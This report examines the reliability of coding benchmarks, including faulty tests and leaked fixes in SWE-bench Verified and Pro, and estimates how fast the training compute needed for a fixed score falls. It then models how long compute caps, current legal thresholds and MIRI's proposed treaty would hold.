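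Extra running compute doesn't explain every match. When Vals AI measured 70.0 percent for both Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen used 1.44 million tokens per task and Sonnet used 1.36 million. The costs were also close, at 91 and 81 cents. Qwen took 17 minutes per task and Sonnet took 6, but speed depends on the hardware as well as the model. The match at 77 percent is the best supported of the five, since it also holds in a common scaffold with similar token use.

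### Faulty and leaked tasks

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent).

In 49 tasks, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't. One task is to improve the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a new function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven tasks had different faults.

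These 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, while Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 percent. Claude Opus 5's 97.0 percent on the Vals AI leaderboard means it passed at least 67 of the 82. The independent researcher's 90.0 percent for Qwen3.6-27B would require passing at least 32. A model can sometimes guess what the tests want, but passing this many suggests the model has seen the fixes or something close to them.

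OpenAI found direct evidence that a model can solve benchmark tasks by recalling details from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes from memory. Given only the identifier of the Django username task described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the human-written fix, with `\Z` in place of `$` in both patterns and the correct line numbers.

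OpenAI didn't check whether any small open models had memorized the benchmark's fixes, so the effect of leaks on the catch-up rate is uncertain. Small models can store less and may remember fewer fixes, in which case leaks would help the closed models more and make the open ones look slower to catch up than they are. But the open models in each match are newer, so their developers had more time to collect text about the benchmark, and a model trained on another model's outputs can learn leaked fixes from them. The Decoder suggests that leaks may inflate the scores of OpenAI's rivals, particularly open models, and that OpenAI could have had a strategic reason to abandon the benchmark. Leaks probably make the measured rate too high, but only tests on new tasks can show by how much.

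Tests that reject correct solutions have a more predictable effect. At a score of 62 percent, these tests matter little because they fail both models on much the same tasks. Near the top of the scale, they limit the leading model's score while the others catch up. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77.2 percent is 386 tasks, equal to 92 percent of the 418 in which OpenAI's audit found no serious fault. Other models may therefore match a score at this level or above sooner than they would on a benchmark with more room for improvement, which would make the estimated catch-up rate too high.

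Some tests have the opposite fault and accept wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues examined patches by Qwen3.5-9B that had passed the tests in their set of checked training tasks. At least 26 percent were wrong, and they could not tell whether another 37 percent were correct. One patch for the data library pandas passed every test but ignored an option that users can set. They also cite a study in which stricter tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. If small models write more such patches than large ones, lenient tests inflate the catch-up rate. Zhang and colleagues measured only one small model, so their results don't show whether small models do.

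OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but audited it too in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected each one by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

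The faults included tests that were too strict, missing or misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The best model's score of 80.3 percent means it solved 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests can account for about 30 of these, since the agents and the researcher found that fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark. The model passed at least 26 others despite strict tests or poor instructions, perhaps by guessing well or because it had seen the answers. OpenAI found leaks in SWE-bench Pro, but they were much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

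Up to a third of the original SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, so Alibaba's repairs could raise scores by many points. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.6 having matching scores on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that they are equally able.

### Results on new tasks

SWE-rebench, the collection of training tasks mentioned earlier, is also a benchmark. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks that use recent issues to limit leaks. The January 2026 round had 48 tasks from code changes made that month. Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder-Next on February 3, so it is very unlikely to have trained the model on them.

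Qwen3-Coder-Next scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too old to appear among the leading results of the January and February SWE-rebench rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the next best comparison, because Alibaba tested it and Qwen3-Coder-Next on the older benchmarks with the same scaffold. The January results come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* and AI-Radar, and the February results come from AI Productivity and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*.

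| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 76.0% | 70.6% | 5.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro, SWE-agent | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2026 (48 tasks) | 47.1% | 40.0% | 7.1 |
| SWE-rebench, February 2026 (57 tasks) | 60.0% | 54.4% | 5.6 |

The gap on new tasks is at most slightly wider than the gap on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent. If leaks or narrow training had produced most of Qwen3-Coder-Next's score, it should have fallen much further behind on them. However, this comparison depends on the scaffold. The gap averaged only 2 points across the three scaffolds Alibaba used for SWE-bench Verified, and about 6 points across the two rounds of SWE-rebench.

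Qwen3-Coder-Next does worse against DeepSeek-V3.2. It led by an average of 1 point across the three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.9 percent in the February round of SWE-rebench and led by 6.5 points. Qwen3-Coder-Next's 4- to 9-fold saving in training compute therefore seems to come with some loss of ability.

These rounds are too small for precise conclusions. Each task counts for about 2 points, so the January gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next is three or four tasks. In the same round, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43.8 percent, less than the older Sonnet 4.5, although Opus 4.5 does better on SWE-bench Verified.

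SWE-bench Pro now has a second version, meant to be cleaner and harder to cheat on. Qwen3.5-9B's starting score on it is 53.8 percent, only about 3 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified, so this small model's ability isn't confined to the older benchmark. But Zhang and colleagues tested no closed model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.5 percent on the first version, which has many broken tasks, so Qwen's higher score doesn't show that a model with 9 billion parameters has overtaken it.

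The most demanding test is DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve that is unrelated to the training run of the same name described earlier. It has 113 tasks in 91 projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are unlikely to have seen them. It also wrote the grading programs by hand to check what the software does rather than how the model wrote it.

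By Alibaba's figures, Qwen3.6-27B matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro two months after Opus 4.6 came out. But it solves fewer than half as many DeepSWE tasks, scoring 13.3 percent against about 28 percent for Opus 4.6 in an earlier set of results. The first Qwen model of this size to beat Opus 4.6 on DeepSWE was Qwen3.8-27B, six months after Opus 4.6 came out. It scores 42.2 percent, which equals the lowest score among the 32 models in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, where the highest is 79.0 percent. On this evidence, the lag is up to four months longer on new tasks.

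The comparison is rough because Datacurve changed how it ran and graded the tasks in June 2026, and the scores may come from different versions. Alibaba also released Qwen3.8-27B after DeepSWE appeared, so it could have trained the model on similar tasks. In the same earlier results, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 10 percent of the tasks and the very large open model DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 8 percent. Many models, not just small open ones, evidently do much better on SWE-bench Verified than on unfamiliar, longer tasks.

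METR's time-horizon measurements or a government evaluation would provide a further check by testers with no product to sell, but neither seems to have been published for the small open models in the release records.

### How much longer the lag becomes

Tests of general ability show lags similar to those in the release records. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. It measures this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

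Small models are further behind. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from February 2026, scores 144.9 on the index. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3, so the lag behind the closed frontier was at least ten months. Comparing Qwen with Claude Opus 4.1, which scores 144.7, would give a lag of under seven months, but Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, after o3 had already reached this level.

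The same index supports a large fall in training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has 142.0 points, slightly fewer than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Epoch AI now estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If Alibaba trained the Qwen model on 36 trillion tokens a year later, training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 51 times less. The uncertainty intervals of the two index scores overlap widely, but the 63-fold fall calculated from coding scores is not just a product of SWE-bench Verified.

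In a separate analysis with data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that can run on a single consumer graphics card (such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500) matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

One small model in its data ranks above or below OpenAI's o1, a model eight months older, depending on the test. Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, released in July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, just above o1's 52. But o1 scored higher on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 75 percent to Qwen's 71. It also led on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, with 1,398 points to 1,382.

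DeepSWE suggests an extra lag of up to four months on new coding tasks. On SWE-rebench, Qwen3-Coder-Next's gap to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 4 points wider than its average gap on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 15 points in the seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, or about 2 points a month, so 4 points correspond to roughly two months. Two to four months is therefore a reasonable estimate, although it is based on only a handful of models and fewer than 250 tasks.

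The next table shows how this affects the catch-up rate, assuming a small model with equal ability on new tasks would have needed the same training compute but would have come out later.

| Models compared | Fall in compute | Yearly rate from release dates | Two months later | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63-fold | 92 | 46 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) and Qwen3-Coder-Next | 67-fold | 29 | 19 | 14 |
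| DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6.1-fold | 15 | 9 | 6 |

A four-month delay cuts the highest rate by more than two-thirds and the other two by half or more. All three still exceed the threefold yearly fall that the older studies of text prediction found.

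## How long a fixed compute cap would hold

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have kept the abilities of the best coding agents of early 2025 out of reach for ten months to three years, depending on the catch-up rate. It would have held for three years only at the slow rate that the older study of text prediction found.

### The formula

Let C0 be the compute an ability needs when a developer first reaches it, and r the catch-up rate. After t years, the ability needs

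C(t) = C0 / r^t

The cap K stops working when C(t) has fallen to K. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(C0/K) / ln r

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each took a little over 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If C0 is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the cap K is 10^24 FLOP, C0/K is 30 and ln(C0/K) is 3.40. At MIRI's median rate, compute requirements fall 16-fold a year, so ln r is 2.77 and the cap holds for 3.40/2.77, or about 1.2 years. The table applies the same calculation to other rates and caps.

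| Catch-up rate, times per year | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 years | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 10 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 16 | 0.4 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 60 | 0.3 years | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |

In the coding comparisons, the training compute needed to reach a fixed score fell by a factor of 6 to 28 a year, after a four-month correction for the longer lag on new tasks. At those rates, the 10^24 cap would hold for 1.0 to 1.9 years.

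Each tenfold tightening of the cap makes it hold 2.1 years longer if the compute needed falls 3x a year, but only ten months longer if it falls 16x a year. Errors in C0 have the same kind of effect. If the first developer needed only a third of the estimated compute, the cap would hold for a year less at the slower rate and about five months less at the faster one. Uncertainty about the rate matters more than either, since going from 3x to 60x a year shortens the time the cap holds by almost three-quarters.

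The time runs from the date the first developer reached the ability, which may be well before the law takes effect. If legislators pass the 10^24 cap nine months after that date, and the rate is 16, the cap would hold for about six more months.

The 1.2 years in the table roughly fits the release records. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, trained with an estimated 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score 11 months after that model's release. Adding two to four months for the longer lag on new tasks gives 13 to 15 months. But Alibaba worked without a cap, and its teacher model probably took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

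### Cases in which the formula gives no date

If the cap is higher than C0, the logarithm and the time are both negative, which means the cap never blocks the ability, because the first developer to reach it could have done so legally. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have blocked any of the coding scores that small open models have since matched, as far as anyone can estimate the compute used to reach them. Claude Opus 4 may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same level with about 5 × 10^25.

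For an ability that nobody has reached, C0 is unknown. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^26 FLOP and did not produce the ability. With today's methods, the ability might need 10^27 FLOP or 10^29. If the compute needed then fell tenfold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would hold for three years in the first case and five in the second. The ability might also depend on a method that nobody has invented, and then no amount of compute would be enough today. The catch-up rate is also unknown, because researchers can measure it only after someone has matched the ability with less compute.

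The rate at which legal models would improve is easier to estimate. Ho and colleagues also compared models with similar training compute and different release dates. On their capability scale, the best results for a given amount of compute rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year, slightly less than the 0.45-unit gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If progress continued at that pace under a fixed cap, the best legal model would improve by nearly the same gap every year.

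### A cap that falls every year

A legislature could try to keep up by lowering the cap as methods improve. Suppose an ability now needs just over 10^24 FLOP and the law sets the cap at 10^24. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, the cap has to fall to 10^23 after one year, 10^22 after two and 10^21 after three to keep the ability out of reach.

At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^21 FLOP on a single H100 chip takes

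10^21 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. The original limit of 10^24 FLOP would have kept a thousand of these chips busy for the same period. Other rates lead to very different limits:

| Catch-up rate, times per year | Cap after three years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 29 days |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 7 days |
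| 60 | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 3 hours |

If the cap starts well below what the ability needs, the regulator can wait before lowering it. With C0 at 3 × 10^25, a rate of 10 and a cap of 10^24, the regulator can wait a year and a half. After that, the cap has to fall at the same pace as in the example.

A cap of 10^21 FLOP would affect far more people than the few companies that train frontier models. Ai2 used about that much compute to train Qwen3-32B into a coding agent. Any university department with a few good graphics cards could exceed the cap in a month.

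Enforcement would also become harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips have done, inspectors check the record, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time, so inspectors could tolerate fairly large gaps in the records, but a run of 10^21 FLOP takes only about 700 hours. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms and training spread across many small sites among the core difficulties of verification.

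### Whether a cap would slow the decline

The formula assumes that the compute needed to reach a given score falls at a constant rate, but a cap might slow that fall. Developers under a cap could no longer train stronger teacher models or run very large experiments, and both have probably contributed to the fall so far.

How much time this adds depends on how soon the rate drops. Suppose the loss of new teachers cuts the rate from 16 to 4, one of the cases considered earlier. If the rate drops immediately, a cap of 10^24 FLOP holds against a C0 of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for 2.5 years instead of 1.2. If developers maintain the old rate for another year by learning from existing models, the requirement falls to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that year. The cap then holds for another five months, so the slower rate adds less than three months.

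A delay of this kind is likely for coding, because open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro already score well above the agents of early 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, and anyone can train new models on their outputs. A cap would have more effect on abilities close to or beyond those of the best existing models.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much a lagging country depends on the leader. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leading country. When the leader pauses, this source of progress runs out as the gap closes, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan assumed the 12 months, based on an existing scenario, and derived the 81 percent from it, so neither figure is evidence of how much a cap would slow anyone. But the same mechanism applies to teacher models.

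The effect of smaller experiments is harder to judge. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the main thing that limits new methods:

growth of methods = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Here growth again means the logarithm of the yearly factor, λ measures how much experiments contribute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows at half its former logarithmic rate, methods also improve at half theirs. A yearly factor of 16 then becomes 4, and any cap lasts twice as long.

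If experimental compute stopped growing altogether, progress would slow down year by year. The same model then gives

t = ((C0/K)^β − 1) / (β × ln r)

where r is the rate when the growth stops. With C0/K at 30 and r at 16, the cap lasts 3.2 years if β is 0.5 and 10.5 years if β is 1. These values of β are only illustrations, but they show how much the answer depends on an economic parameter that is difficult to measure. Whitfill and colleagues also built their model for progress at the frontier, so it doesn't include the compute that followers save by distillation.

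A cap on single training runs wouldn't limit total experimental compute, because a company could still run as many experiments below the cap as it could afford. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied a stricter kind of cap, on the total operations or the hardware that a researcher may use. It catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original experiments had taken. The experiments for the first Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/25,000 of a 10^24 FLOP cap. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

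Limiting each researcher to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett thinks even this overstates the effect, since researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. But he counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed whether an idea worked in large models. The figures also cover only base training, not distillation or reinforcement learning.

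Compute caps may restrict research more over time. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median experiment will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett expects that a cap at that level could then slow progress.

AI systems that do research could make training compute requirements fall faster. Barnett's later paper, *The Closing Window*, argues that such systems could improve algorithms quickly just by running, without a new large training run. A cap on training would not restrict them. Whitfill and colleagues rule out such rapid improvement by assuming in their model that more research labour doesn't help when compute for experiments is the bottleneck. If they are wrong about the bottleneck, requirements could fall faster under a cap than at any time on record.

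### Caps that count only added compute

A cap also has to specify how to treat models built on earlier ones. If it counts only the added compute, it hardly limits coding agents, because the fine-tuning runs described earlier used only about a thousandth of a 10^24 cap and started from models that are already public.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats falling training compute requirements as a general gap in compute thresholds, along with distillation and the compute that people use to run a model.

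Counting cumulative compute closes part of the gap but would be hard to enforce. Qwen3-32B took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so under a cumulative cap of 10^24 FLOP, even an hour of fine-tuning it would be illegal. Thousands of people already have copies of such models, and the authorities would have to find out who was training them on ordinary office hardware.

The EU's rule for deciding who is responsible for a modified model falls in between. Under draft EU guidance from 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a company would be presumed to take on the duties for the most powerful models if its modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The EU's AI Office assumed that no existing modification was that large. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came close, with about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP of added compute.

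### Thresholds in current law

Current legal thresholds trigger duties but do not forbid any training run. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings additional duties. A developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

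California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. California's law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

If the compute needed to match the coding agents of early 2025 falls 16-fold a year, an ability that first needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP drops below the EU's threshold in about five months. It was already below the 10^26 threshold. This matters less than it would under a cap, because the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. California also anticipated the problem. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic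 risk, which may require further legislation.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down, and there are reasons for both. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to cope with that number or raise their thresholds.

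A single compute threshold can't for long both limit supervision to the most powerful models of the day and keep track of a particular dangerous ability. A regulator would have to raise the threshold for the first purpose but lower it for the second, because that ability needs less compute every year.

### A proposed ban on large training runs

The most detailed proposal for an actual cap comes from MIRI, and one of its authors is Aaron Scher, who produced the median catch-up rate of 16. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It aims to prevent AI that is much more capable than humans at all mental tasks, possibly for decades. The treaty would apply these limits:

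| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models older than the treaty | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval from US and Chinese inspectors, using only methods on an official list |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Scher and colleagues set the main limit slightly below DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10^24 FLOP because they expected models of that size to be safe with 2025 methods and wanted to leave some room for better methods. About three months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder-Next, which scored about as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified with an estimated half of the permitted compute. It did less well on new tasks, so some of the buffer remained. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, including today's coding agents.

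The separate limit on post-training covers the 50 to 100 models that, by the group's count, had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Since many of them are public, the treaty can't stop people from using them, but it could prevent large changes. The limit of 10^23 FLOP would still allow a lot of training on coding, though. Reinforcement learning on a model with 27 billion active parameters takes about 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 300,000 tokens per attempt, the limit would allow about 1.5 million attempts at coding tasks, compared with the 10,240 that Zhang and colleagues used to improve Qwen3.5-9B. The fine-tuning runs behind SERA and OpenSWE all used less than 10^22 FLOP, so they would not have needed approval.

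The treaty would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit format at 50 percent utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which is long enough to make an illegal run impractical. But if the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls tenfold from 10^24 FLOP, the same chips can produce it in about ten weeks. A second tenfold fall would cut that to about a week.

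A technical body could propose changes to the limits as methods improve. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need approval from both the United States and China. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Miotti and Wasil, would have countries meet at least once a year to review its threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, a limit that was right at one yearly meeting would be 16 times too high by the next.

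### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues don't expect a limit on compute to be enough, so their treaty would also restrict research on ways to greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, on training methods that evade monitoring, and on better AI chips. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

Their main argument is a calculation like the one above, in which the compute needed falls threefold a year. The largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be smaller than a single H100 after three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. They add that progress can come in jumps that leave no time to adjust the limits. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute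 needed 7.2-fold.

*The Closing Window* makes the same case with rates from 3 to 60, and concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than "a few months". The formula gives such a short period only if the cap is just below the compute that the ability needs. With a thirtyfold margin, the cap lasts ten months even at a rate of 60. But both ten months and three years are far short of the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

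The formula can be turned around to show how far research restrictions would have to slow the decline. For a cap to hold for T years, the rate can be at most

r = (C0/K)^(1/T)

With a thirtyfold margin, a cap would last ten years only if the training compute needed to reach a fixed score fell by a factor of no more than 1.4 a year, and twenty years only if it fell by no more than 1.2. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year from better data and model designs, in experiments without synthetic data or reinforcement learning. At that rate the cap would last seven and a half years. To make it last ten years or more, governments would therefore have to suppress distillation and much of the ordinary improvement in data and model design.

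It is uncertain whether governments could restrict AI research. Scher and colleagues think relatively few people would need to be monitored. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they suggest interviews, protection for whistleblowers and paid work in other fields. They accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could misuse these powers, but they consider the risks of unrestricted development greater.

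Work on coding agents would be particularly hard to restrict. Much of the recent progress came from collecting and filtering recordings of solved tasks, which looks like ordinary software engineering and needs little compute. *The Closing Window* adds that countries may refuse to let inspectors into secret military programmes, and that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

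### What a temporary cap could still achieve

A compute cap can delay new abilities even if it doesn't block existing ones for long. Without a cap, the best models improve because developers use both more compute and better methods. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. A cap stops this growth and forces developers back to smaller runs, so models can then improve only through better methods.

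Suppose again that the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP, and that a new ability would need ten times as much with today's methods. The table compares how long developers would take to reach that ability without a cap and with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, if methods improved equally fast in both cases.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Without a cap | With a cap of 10^24 FLOP | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
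| 3.5-fold | 10 months | 5.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 3.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 16-fold | 6 months | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |

Even at the fast rate, the cap delays the ability by about two years. The delay would be longer if losing large experiments and new teacher models also slowed the improvement in methods. Whitfill and colleagues also forecast delays, though from slower growth in compute rather than a cap. Based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, they expect AI agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80 percent of the time, they forecast a seven-year delay.

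A delay is useful only if governments can keep the cap in force, and Gan's model shows one reason this could become harder each year. Companies continue to install chips during a pause, so the later a country secretly breaks the agreement, the faster it can catch up with the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and the time to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Both countries find it worthwhile to pay for enough monitoring only until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The exact months depend on assumed costs and benefits, but a growing stock of chips would weaken any cap that relies on catching violations in time.

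Other critics doubt that compute is the right thing to limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Coding benchmark results partly support this criticism, since models with similar scores can differ tenfold in training compute.

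Defenders of compute limits mostly accept these points but reply that the alternatives come too late. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing a finished model doesn't solve this if the model is already dangerous. *The Closing Window* points out that no one can verify that its developer has deleted every copy. Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

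*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes to keep compute as the trigger and use tests to set the limit. Regulators would test the best models trained below the cap and lower the cap as those models approached the forbidden ability. They would need to act quickly, because if the compute required falls 16-fold a year, an ability that now needs ten times the legal limit will be achievable within it after ten months.
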